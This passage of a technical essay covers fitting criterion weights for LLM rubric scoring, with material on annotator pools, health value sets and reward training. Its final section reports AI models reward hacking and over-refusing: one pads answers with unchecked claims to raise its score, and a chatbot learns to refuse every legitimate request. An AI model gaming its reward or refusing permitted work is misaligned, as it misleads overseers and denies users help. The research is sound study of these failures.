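The last column shows that regression's fit to the original data can overstate its accuracy on new cases. For the graduate students, the correlations fell from 0.69 to 0.57 and from 0.54 to 0.38 on new cases, and equal weights did better both times. With 861 patients, the correlation did not fall on new cases, and regression did much better than equal weights.

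Dawes lists the grades twice because two groups of judges predicted them, so he has three separate real-world comparisons. Equal weights did better in two, both with small samples, and worse in one. In a fifth comparison, experimenters calculated the value of ellipses by multiplying pairs of features, such as size and greyness, and adding the products. A plain sum of the features correlated at 0.97 with this value, as high as a sum with the best possible weights.

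Dawes also fitted weights to the judges' own predictions, which is much closer to what designers do with annotators. When he used those weights to predict the outcomes, they did better than the judges, because a formula applies the same weights every time, but worse than equal weights in every comparison. For the faculty ratings, for instance, the judges reached 0.19, the weights fitted to them 0.25 and equal weights 0.48. Random weights with the right signs averaged 0.39.

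The case for fitting the weights depends on the goal. Annotators' judgements are the right target if the goal is to reproduce their choices. But if those judgements only stand in for another outcome, such as whether advice will help a patient, weights that match them more closely may predict that outcome less well.

### When equal weights are close enough

Dawes's argument requires designers to know which direction is better on each criterion, or to score the criteria so that higher is always better. They must also put the criteria on a common scale, and the criteria should not be negatively correlated with one another.

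The last condition matters because it determines how far different weights can disagree. Take two standardised criteria with correlation r. One function weights them 2 to 1 and another 1 to 2. The correlation between the two totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

If the scores are normally distributed, this also determines how often the two functions rank a random pair the same way.

| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between totals | Pairs ranked the same way |
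|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

When answers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, even a fourfold change in the ratio of the weights reverses the ranking in only 7% of pairs. The weights matter much more when criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do. They also matter more in pairs selected for their trade-offs, so testing on such pairs will exaggerate how much fitting helps on everyday outputs.

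In the extreme case, one option is better on everything, so the choice of weights doesn't matter. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree how to weight stopping power against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders, so two researchers weighted all three equally, and the city council accepted the result. Only eight bullets were not clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight.

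The number of judgements matters too. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 observations per predictor before regression beats equal weights on new cases, though he adds that it depends on the data. Standard regression theory shows why. Suppose the best possible weights would reach a correlation of R with the ratings and equal weights would reach r. Equal weights lose a fixed R² − r² of the variance, however much data there is. Estimating K weights from N ratings loses about (1 − R²) × K/(N − K), which shrinks as N grows. Fitting therefore wins roughly when

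N/K > 1 + (1 − R²) / (R² − r²).

| Best possible correlation | Equal-weights correlation | Ratings needed per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 79 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 19 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 3 |

Dawes's rule fits the second row. For his psychiatric patients, the formula gives about nine cases per predictor, and the data had 78 per predictor. The formula is for unpenalised regression on ratings, so it is only a guide for preference pairs. But it shows that the amount of data needed depends on how noisy the judgements are and how far the best weights are from equal.

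Fairly even fitted weights don't prove that equal weights are right. Roy and colleagues report a measure of evenness that is 1 when all weights have the same size. Their lists of 20 criteria average 0.92, but 20 weights drawn at random from a normal distribution would score about 0.91.

### Known and unseen tasks

The e-commerce study is the largest recent comparison of fitted weights with equal weights. Liang and colleagues tested the fitted weights on new requests for tasks in the fitting data, then on 68 tasks, leaving each one out of the fitting data in turn.

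| Weights | New requests, known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.52% | 82.59% |
| One set for all tasks | 85.15% | 84.64% |
| One set per category | 87.09% | 84.84% |
| One set per task | 88.96% | – |

Fitting gains 6.4 points on known tasks. On unseen tasks, one shared set of weights gains 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.9. Most of the benefit on known tasks comes from tailoring the weights to each task. Category weights are 1.9 points ahead of the shared set on known tasks but only 0.2 ahead on unseen ones, which is not statistically significant. The category weights mostly fit the particular tasks in each category, so little of their advantage carried over to new tasks of the same kind.

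Weights fitted to each task separately still did worse than equal weights with 21 pairs per task, but did better with 52. The break-even point is therefore between 1.4 and 3.4 pairs per criterion, far below Dawes's 15 or 20. The test used only pairs with a unanimous choice, which removes much of the noise, and did not allow negative weights, which rules out many bad fits.

Liang and colleagues also tested the weights on a larger set that included pairs with a split vote. The gain over equal weights fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Since the larger set contains all the unanimous pairs, the gain on the remaining pairs must have been only about three points.

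Two details of the baseline may exaggerate these gains. First, Liang and colleagues average the raw scores from 0 to 10, so criteria with widely spread scores count for more than others. Equal weights on standardised scores might do better or worse. Second, they count ties as errors. Equal weights on whole-number scores produce ties fairly easily, whereas fitted weights rarely do. If 4% of pairs tied under equal weights, settling each one by a coin toss would add two points to the baseline's accuracy, about as much as the entire gain on unseen tasks. Giving half credit for ties would show how much of the gain they explain.

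Better criterion scores can help almost as much as better weights. With scores from one LLM judge, equal weights reached 73% to 75%, depending on the judge. Averaging the scores of three judges raised this to 82.5%, though fewer ties may explain part of the improvement. The best single judge reached 83.1% with weights fitted to each task, which took thousands of human preferences.

### Importance weights without preference data

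Two studies from October 2026, neither of which fitted weights to preferences, seem to disagree about whether weighting helps. Qian and colleagues found no consistent gain from more elaborate weighting, while Yang and colleagues reported gains over equal weights on all six of their benchmarks.

The main difference is that the baseline, Qian and colleagues' simplest method, uses importance ratings rather than equal weights. A language model rates the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and these ratings become the weights. Adding a correction that lowers the weights of overlapping criteria reduced accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with the other. These results show that the correction adds little to importance ratings, but not how importance ratings compare with equal weights.

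Yang and colleagues tested both approaches and their own method, which compares criteria two at a time, against equal weights. The table gives the percentage of preference pairs each method got right, with half credit for ties.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by an LLM | Correction for overlap | Comparisons of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
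| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

On RubricBench, which supplied half of Qian and colleagues' requests, direct weights and the correction for overlap differ by 0.2 points, so the two studies agree where they can be compared. On four of the other benchmarks, the correction scores 1.3 to 2.9 points higher than direct weights. It achieves 38% to 93% of the gain from importance comparisons without using any information about importance. Equal weights probably do worse here in good part because they count the same merit twice.

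The gain also depends on which model checks the criteria. Across five checking models, it ranged from 1.3 to 4.6 points on the hard chat questions and from 0.3 to 2.9 points on RM-Bench. Most values of the method's main setting gave similar results, so tuning that setting to each benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Their results are also compatible with Dawes's. His predictors were a few measures that experts already considered relevant, such as test scores and past grades, while the lists in these benchmarks are specific to each request and can mix essentials with trivia. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an answer that names the wrong capital of France wins under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Equal weights suit such a list poorly, but fitting can't help either, because a list written for one request comes with only about one pair of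 answers. A language model can rate the importance of each item without preference data, so it can improve on equal weights where regression would fail.

Designers with a fixed list can refit the weights on a tenth, a quarter and half of the requests, and compare each fit with equal weights on standardised scores, using held-out requests. If the fitted weights still do worse when fitted on all the training data, the fit should keep a strong pull towards equal weights until there are more judgements.

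## Testing the weights on other annotators

Testing on held-out requests shows whether the weights work on new items, but the labels still come from the same people. If those people care unusually strongly about accuracy, weights that favour accuracy will do well on both the fitting pairs and the held-out pairs. Measuring how much the weights depend on the annotator pool requires judgements from other people.

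Suppose a second pool of annotators compares the six pairs of answers from the earlier example. They make the same choices as the first pool except on pairs 3 and 6, where they prefer the clearer answer to the more accurate one. The table shows how many choices each of three weights reproduces.

| Weight on accuracy | First pool | Second pool | Both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
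| 0.63 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 12 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 12 |

A designer who fitted the weights to the first pool might well have chosen 0.7. Compared with equal weights, 0.7 matches one more of the first pool's choices but three fewer of the second's. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.6 reproduces all of the second pool's choices, but the best weights for the first pool lie between 0.6 and 0.8. More pairs from the first pool would only have confirmed the designer's choice.

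The gap can be large even if the fit is perfect. If one function weights two uncorrelated criteria 2 to 1 and another weights them 1 to 2, they rank about 80% of pairs the same way, as calculated earlier. If two pools of annotators applied these weights without error, a function fitted perfectly to one pool would score 100% on that pool's held-out pairs and about 80% on the other's.

### Why two pools disagree

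Two pools of annotators may disagree because of random error, because they had different instructions or knowledge, or because they value different things. Designers need to find out which cause applies, because each calls for a different response.

Random error alone could produce the mismatch in the table. If two pools had identical preferences and each recorded choice had a 10% chance of being a mistake, they would disagree on at least two of six pairs about 30% of the time. To check for this, designers can combine the pools, split the people at random into two new ones many times, and refit the weights each time. If the real pools differ no more than the random ones do, there is no evidence that their preferences differ. Each person's judgements have to stay together in the split, because they all reflect the same tastes.

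Two pools of annotators who want the same thing can still judge answers differently because their instructions or expertise differ. For example, a patient may prefer a readable answer that recommends the wrong dose because she can't tell that the dose is wrong. The fitted weight on accuracy will then be low, however much she cares about accuracy. Designers can test this explanation by giving both pools the same instructions and the missing facts. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) suggests, for example, showing some annotators the output of a fact-checker. If the gap between the pools' fitted weights closes, the pools differed in their knowledge or their instructions.

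These corrections don't remove differences in values. Two people may both know that an answer is accurate and still disagree about whether its accuracy makes up for its blunt tone. They will also tend to make the same choices when they see the pair again, whereas they may not repeat a slip. More data will make the estimates of their weights more precise but won't bring the two sets of weights closer together.

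### Leaving out people as well as items

The most direct test is to leave out one annotator at a time, fit the weights to everyone else's judgements and measure how well they predict that annotator's. If the annotators fall into groups, such as doctors and patients, designers should also leave out each group in turn. Leaving out one doctor at a time tests the weights on people much like those they were fitted to, so it can't show how well the weights would predict the judgements of a group missing from the fit.

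The test has to leave out requests as well as annotators. If three people judged every pair, removing one person's votes still leaves two votes on each pair in the fitting data, so any peculiarity of the answers being compared will have influenced the weights. It is best to measure agreement with new people on new requests, then compare it with agreement with the original people on new requests. The drop between the two figures measures how much the weights depend on the original annotators. The same comparison should be made for equal weights, because some people are harder to predict.

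The number of people limits how precise any of this can be. Suppose people's true weights on accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.2, and estimating one person's weight from 100 choices adds an error of 0.1. With J people, the standard error of the average weight is

√((0.2² + 0.1²) / J).

For five people this is 0.10. Doubling the number of choices from each person only reduces it to 0.095, whereas doubling the number of people reduces it to 0.07. A study with thousands of votes from a handful of annotators may therefore estimate those annotators' weights well but everyone else's poorly. To get a realistic interval for a wider population, designers can resample people in the bootstrap, as they would resample requests to allow for new items.

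### Comparing separate fits

Designers with enough data from each group can fit the groups separately and compare the weights. For one criterion, the usual statistic is

z = (w_A − w_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where w_A and w_B are the two groups' weights and each SE is a standard error. A z beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the groups had the same weight, though with twenty criteria one such result will often turn up by chance. Weights from logistic regression need the rescaling described earlier before this comparison.

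Overlapping criteria complicate this test because two groups can have very different weights on, for example, accuracy and use of sources, and still rank almost every answer the same way. Applying both functions to the same outputs and comparing the totals is therefore worthwhile too.

Kitch and Shah compared human and LLM reviewers of the same 2024 conference papers in this way. They fitted a separate function to about 27,800 reviews from each source, then applied each function to the human reviewers' criterion scores and compared the resulting overall ratings. The root-mean-square difference from the human function was about 1.0 point on the ten-point scale for GPT-4o and 2.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Both models are now old, but the gap between their results is a reason to check LLM annotators before using their judgements to set weights for people.

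Refitting can also adapt a scoring function to a new pool with little effort. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares it with rewriting an LLM judge's instructions. For each source of labels, the researchers chose six attributes of the answers, then either refitted the six weights or turned the attributes into written criteria for the judge. Refitting did better on held-out labels by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points across three models. However, the sources had a median of 2,131 training pairs, far more than most designers can collect from a second pool.

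Even a simpler adjustment may fail with very few judgements. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports an attempt to match LLM judges' scores to human ratings by stretching and shifting the scores on each criterion. With fewer than about 40 human-rated items, the 95% interval for the adjusted scores' correlation with held-out ratings included zero. For one of the two models, the adjusted scores did worse than the original ones at every number of rated items tested. Refitting a full set of weights involves more choices and probably needs more data.

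### Shared weights with personal deviations

Between one fit for everybody and a separate fit for each person, there is a compromise that works like the three-level weights for e-commerce tasks. Every annotator has the shared weights w plus a personal deviation u_a:

P(annotator a prefers x to x′) = σ((w + u_a)·d),

where d is again the list of score differences. A penalty pulls each deviation towards zero. For a single weight, the result is approximately

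personal weight = shared weight + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (own estimate − shared weight).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true weights across people, and s is the error in the estimate from one person's choices. Suppose the shared weight is 0.5, the estimate from one annotator's choices alone is 0.8, and τ is 0.2. If s is 0.1, the model gives this annotator a weight of 0.74. If the annotator has made only a few choices and s is 0.4, the weight is 0.56. With no choices, the weight is 0.5. An estimate of τ near zero means that people weight the criterion much alike.

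*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a data set of mental-health questions annotated by clinicians. It uses a Bradley–Terry model with annotator-specific parameters to limit overfitting while preserving real differences between annotators. Such models still need a fair amount of data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) applies the same approach to groups of questions and models instead of people. It lets the weights vary between groups in its larger data set, but for a set of 169 votes it uses one shared set of weights and lets only a constant vary by academic field.

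Hashemi and colleagues took personal calibration further by replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation between a user and an IT-support chatbot, including one about overall satisfaction. The network used GPT-3.5's answer probabilities to predict how a particular annotator would rate the conversation from 1 to 4. Each layer multiplied its inputs by W + W_a, where W is shared by all annotators and W_a is specific to annotator a. The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to artificial conversations, then tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of the same annotators had held and rated.

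Knowing who gave a rating can improve even the shared part of such a model. If three generous annotators rate a poor conversation, the model can attribute the high ratings to their generosity rather than to the conversation. On the real conversations, removing the personal parameters raised the root-mean-square error from 0.42 to 0.60 points and lowered the correlation with the actual ratings from 0.35 to 0.20.

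The size of this gain is hard to judge because the paper's reported errors and correlations are inconsistent. On the artificial conversations, always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.82, so the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.82. Predictions that correlate with them at 0.40 can't have an error below 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.75, yet the reported error is 0.396. The researchers may have calculated the correlations within smaller groups, such as one annotator's ratings, although they say the correlations cover all annotators and conversations.

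Another of their experiments helps separate annotators' priorities from how they use the rating scale. This time the network also received each annotator's own answers to the eight specific questions. The table gives the results on the real conversations.

| Version of the network | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With personal parameters | 0.289 | 0.717 |
| Without personal parameters | 0.389 | 0.582 |
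| Without them, but with a correction for each person's use of the scale | 0.302 | 0.650 |

The correction can stretch or squeeze a person's predicted ratings but can't change their order. It recovers half of the lost correlation and most of the lost accuracy. Much of what looks like a personal set of weights may therefore be a habit of giving high or low marks. That habit wouldn't matter if annotators chose between two outputs.

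Because all 13 test annotators had also supplied training data, the study doesn't show how well the method would work for new annotators. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, test that case with a system that tutors students who arrive one after another, each with 24 questions. For every question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student chooses one. Each student has a weight for every style and another for how well a style suits the question. The system learns from earlier students how these weights tend to vary, uses that pattern as its first estimate of a new student's weights, and updates the estimate after every choice.

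The researchers measure regret, which is how far the two displayed answers fall short of the best one for that student. Some regret is unavoidable because the system must show two different styles. On students and topics not used in its design, the system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret from showing styles at random. This was a little over half of what the best fixed weights for each student, chosen with hindsight, would have removed.

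A language model played all the students, so these results are weak evidence of how much real students differ. To check the model, two of the authors judged which answer a described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of them, and the model agreed with each author slightly more often. So the model is about as good as another person at guessing what a described student would like, but real students might choose differently.

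### How much reviewers' differences matter

Whether differences between annotators matter depends on the decisions that follow from their judgements. Kitch and Shah estimate the effect on paper acceptances at ICLR 2026, using the 75,859 reviews described earlier. They fit one function to all the reviews to represent how the community turns criterion scores into an overall rating. They then compare each reviewer's overall rating with the function's rating for the same criterion scores. The gap, which they call commensuration bias, averages 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

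To see how the gaps affect decisions, they simulate a simple conference that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, at the real acceptance rate of 29%. They run it once with the actual ratings and once with the community function's ratings. Nearly 16% of decisions change. If the acceptance rate stays at 29%, about half of these changes are from accept to reject, so more than a quarter of the accepted papers lose their place. The share is this high partly because many papers are near the borderline. In the same simulation, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would reverse about 30% of decisions.

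The simulation leaves out area chairs, who make the real decisions and read the reviews rather than just averaging the ratings. Kitch and Shah also point out that a reviewer may have a good reason to depart from the community function, such as a merit or flaw that none of the three criteria covers.

Rounding is another problem, because reviewers can give only even numbers while the community function can give any value. Even a reviewer who followed the function perfectly would have to round to the nearest level. If the function's values were spread evenly between levels, the average rounding error would be about 0.5 points, which is over half of the average gap. Some of the 16% therefore probably comes from rounding and passing inconsistency, so lasting differences in priorities would account for only part of it. Estimating that part would require several reviews from each reviewer.

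The gaps can still help identify reviews that deserve a second look. Conference organisers have alerted area chairs to reviews with large gaps, which allows for the possibility that the reviewer was right.

### Health weights in different countries

Researchers have fitted the weights of the function that scores the EQ-5D health questionnaire separately for more than 30 countries. In the current version, people report problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels from none to extreme. The function starts at 1 for full health and subtracts an amount for each problem. A score of 0 is equivalent to being dead, and states that people consider worse than being dead have negative scores. Health economists multiply the score by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments.

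The annotators are members of the public. Their main task is to say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with certain health problems. A regression on their answers gives the amounts to subtract, which together make up a country's value set. Ireland and Uganda have very different value sets, according to *In varietate concordia* (Pinheiro, Feldens and colleagues, 2024) and *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol*.

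| | Ireland | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for extreme anxiety or depression | 0.646 | 0.282 |
| Dimension with the most weight | Anxiety or depression | Pain or discomfort |
| Dimension with the least weight | Usual activities | Anxiety or depression |
| Respondents used in the fit | 1,000 | 492 |

A treatment that freed someone from extreme anxiety or depression for ten years would gain about 6.5 quality-adjusted life years under the Irish weights and 2.8 under the Ugandan ones. Treatments would also rank differently in the two countries. Under the Ugandan weights, relieving extreme pain for a year gains 0.798 quality-adjusted life years, nearly three times as much as relieving extreme anxiety or depression. Under the Irish weights, relieving extreme pain gains less than relieving extreme anxiety or depression.

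Sampling error can't explain the difference of 0.364 between the Irish and Ugandan figures for anxiety or depression. The Ugandan figure has a standard error of 0.011, and even if the Irish standard error were five times as large, the difference would be more than six standard errors. But the Ugandan researchers also followed a shorter "Lite" protocol and used a different statistical model.

The value sets for England and the whole United Kingdom show how much method can matter, even when the populations are nearly the same. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both sets to the answers of 7,169 people. The averages were almost identical, at 0.885 with the English weights and 0.891 with the British ones. Among people who described their health as very bad, however, the average was 0.313 with the English weights and 0.243 with the British ones, mainly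 because the two sets treat pain differently. The worst possible state scores −0.285 in the English set and −0.567 in the British one.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make up a small part of the UK population, so they can hardly explain such a large gap. The studies also differed in the tasks they gave respondents, their statistical models and when the interviews took place, and a government-commissioned review had raised concerns about how some of the English interviews were conducted. Still, the gap of 0.28 for the worst state covers all five dimensions combined, while Ireland and Uganda differ by 0.36 on a single dimension. Method may well explain part of the difference between those two countries, but their priorities seem likely to differ too.

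Differences between neighbouring countries are often smaller. Among the 13 European Union countries that Pinheiro and colleagues compared, pain had the most weight in nine, and France, Poland, Portugal and Romania ranked all five dimensions in the same order. The researchers sorted the countries into five clusters with similar weights, so that policymakers without local evidence could look first to countries in the same cluster. Some countries changed cluster when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the weights.

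Researchers sometimes have to borrow weights from another population. *Test–retest reliability of the EQ-5D-5L and the reworded QOLIBRI-OS* applied the British value set to answers from Italy, which had none of its own at the time. Designers who apply weights fitted in one country to users in another usually don't know how much the two populations differ.

### Who supplies the facts and who supplies the weights

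If groups really want different things, statistics can describe the disagreement but can't determine whose weights to use. The Denver police study, in which two researchers gave equal weight to three criteria for choosing a bullet, shows one way to divide the question.

In 1974, Denver's police chief recommended hollow-point bullets because the standard ones did not reliably stop an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Dawes recounts that people argued for or against particular bullets without separating what a bullet should achieve from what each bullet would do. As a result, policymakers were making technical judgements they weren't trained to make, while ballistics experts were deciding policy.

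The researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which effects mattered, then had ballistics experts rate every bullet on those effects without recommending one. It made sense for the policymakers to set the weights too, but they could not agree, so equal weights were used instead. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure than the standard bullet.

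Weighting the three criteria equally gave harm about two thirds of the total weight, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. If the policymakers had listed only injury and stopping power, equal weights would have given harm half. People who choose the criteria therefore also influence the weights, even if nobody discusses numbers.

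The same division of labour would suit many scoring functions. Doctors can judge whether an answer recommends a safe dose, and patients can say how much reassurance they would give up for more detail. Patients who compare whole answers should see the doctors' verdict on the dose, or their failure to notice an unsafe one will affect their choices. In the travel study by Qu and colleagues, travellers could have made the overall choices, with experts checking whether each plan was practical. The argument for having experts choose, as the study did, is that they may know from experience what travellers later regret, which a first-time visitor can't know from comparing two plans.

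### Pooled, separate or equal weights

Some decisions need a single set of weights. A health service with one budget has to compare treatments for different patients on the same scale, and a public ranking of AI models needs a single order. Pooling everyone's judgements gives one set of weights and makes the most of scarce data. NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, has used the new UK value set in its standard analyses since 27 August 2026. *Factors Influencing Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Spinocerebellar Ataxia* found that English and German value sets for an older version of the questionnaire differed significantly, and used a European set for all patients.

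A pooled fit favours whoever supplied the most judgements, so designers should decide before fitting how much each group counts, for example by its share of the eventual users. Even then, different weights may tie for the highest total agreement. In the table of two pools, weights of 0.5 and 0.63 both reproduce ten of the twelve choices. A weight of 0.5 matches all of one pool's choices and misses two of the other's, while 0.63 misses one in each. A designer who wants to protect the less satisfied pool would choose 0.63.

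An average can also represent a view that nobody holds. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' work on financial tasks, an LLM judge's scores for the quality of final answers fell between those of two human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators' average better than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.72 against 0.57). That is a good result if the annotators differ only in strictness, but less reassuring if they want different things. Hashemi and colleagues suggest predicting each trusted annotator's rating and combining the predictions in a way that suits the task. Averaging treats everyone's satisfaction as equally important. Lawyers searching for relevant documents might instead take the highest rating, so that they review any document at least one colleague would have flagged.

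Separate weights avoid the compromise and make most sense when each person receives their own output. One student can have proofs and another worked examples without either losing anything. Designers can also give people different criteria. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives a list of criteria from each user's history and weights them all equally, so designers don't have to fit weights for each user.

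Separate weights for each person require more data and a record of what that person likes, and totals calculated with different weights can't be compared. Hashemi and colleagues warn that such a record needs careful protection, and that a system could use it to keep people engaged by confirming their biases or provoking outrage. Fitting a function to someone's choices doesn't show whether satisfying them is good for that person.

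Equal weights are a reasonable choice when a pool is too small, when nobody can say who belongs in it, or when the parties are deadlocked, as in Denver. They also often predict nearly as well as fitted weights, as Dawes found. But they ignore evidence about what people want. If nearly everyone in every group cares more about accuracy than formatting, weighting the two equally represents none of the groups. Equal weights also still depend on how finely someone has divided the list of criteria, as the Denver criteria show.

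Before choosing a set of weights, designers can check whether the choice matters by scoring the same outputs with each group's weights, the pooled weights and equal weights. If the same output comes first every time, the groups can agree on it without agreeing on the weights. If the order changes, designers can publish the ranking under each set of weights and say which groups prefer which result.

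## Using the fitted score to train a model

Every test described so far scores existing outputs. Reinforcement learning uses the score to train a model that produces new outputs, which may look quite different from those used to fit the weights.

One common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model writes several answers. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Over many steps, the model increasingly produces whatever answers raise the total most easily, including kinds that no annotator judged.

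Suppose annotators care equally about accuracy and completeness, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 in the fitting data. Because they overlap so much, a noisy fit might give accuracy a weight of 0.1 and completeness 0.9. If scores are normally distributed, these weights still rank 92% of random pairs the same way equal weights would, so a test on held-out pairs would probably not reveal the error. The table shows what can happen in training.

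| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Fitted score | Score under the annotators' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Slightly better on both | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Padded with unchecked claims | 1 | 8 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The padded answer gets the highest reward, although the annotators would rank it last. If training produced enough answers like it to lower the correlation to −0.8, the same weights would rank only 63% of pairs correctly.

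If a criterion has zero weight, the score doesn't penalize a model for getting worse on it. If every answer in the fitting data was about the same length, the fit can't show how much annotators value brevity and may well give it a weight of zero. During training, answers can then grow to ten times that length without losing any reward.

Neural reward models have the same weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a more trusted model.

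### Completeness at the expense of accuracy

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed something close to the padded answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own weighted checklist, and an LLM judge decided which items an answer met. The reward was a weighted sum like those in the earlier sections, although the weights weren't fitted to preferences.

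Three leading LLMs then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

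The reason may be that about 90% of the checklists' weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on items that forbid something or check whether claims are true. Over training, the share of items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. LLMs also gave all the verdicts, and human readers might have objected less to the longer answers.

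Errors in the criterion scores can also grow during training. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share, weighted by importance, all three reference LLMs rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Even perfectly fitted weights can't correct these errors, because they multiply whatever scores the judge supplies.

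### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is an early example of training a language model with fitted weights. The researchers wanted to control when a chatbot refuses a request and how it words the refusal. Training on preference data had sometimes produced the wrong behaviour. For example, when ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such a problem often meant collecting new labels, so the researchers instead fitted their weights to rankings derived from a written policy.

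The policy says which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly and which it should decline with empathy. The researchers broke it down into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". An LLM grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. Further scores give the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Depending on the kind of response required, there are 18 to 23 scores φ_k in total, which add a linear term to the reward:

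total reward = R_helpful + Σ w_k φ_k.

R_helpful comes from a neural reward model that knows only about helpfulness.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had an LLM write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, the four answers were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines their order, so nobody had to rank them. The researchers then minimised a hinge loss on the total reward, with the usual margin of one point.

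Because the loss applies to the total score, the size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 4 points and an ideal refusal 1. The rules must then give the refusal at least 4 more points than the dangerous answer to produce the required 1-point lead. Doubling every weight could reverse the ranking here, although it would not change the ranking if the scoring function were used alone.

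About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, as expected with so few weights to fit. People labelled only 518 answers, and the researchers used these to improve the grader's instructions.

In a human evaluation, the trained model avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of legitimate requests, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 97.1. A model trained on human safety data scored 91.7. It avoided disallowed content 100% of the time but answered only 84.7% of legitimate requests, so the advantage of the rules came entirely from fewer needless refusals. The evaluators were members of the research team who knew the policy well, so the result measures how closely each model followed the policy. The weights also reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the policy, and they could have made the hotline mistake themselves. However, correcting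 a rule takes less work than relabelling data.

Training also exposed a gap in the human data. In the first attempt, only a third of the legitimate requests came with an example of a badly rated refusal, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The chatbot learned to refuse every legitimate request in the evaluation. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand before they could use it as a baseline.

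### Fitted and hand-set weights in training

In an appendix to the same paper, Mu and colleagues come close to testing what fitting adds during training. They replaced the fitted weights on the five classes with evenly spaced ones, from 1 for an ideal answer through 1/3 and −1/3 to −1 for a disallowed one. In another run they multiplied these weights by ten. The table gives the results for a smaller model, as measured by automatic checks.

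| Weights | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 | 67.5% |

(The paper's table of raw results appears to have the headings of the first two measures the wrong way round. The order here matches its text.)

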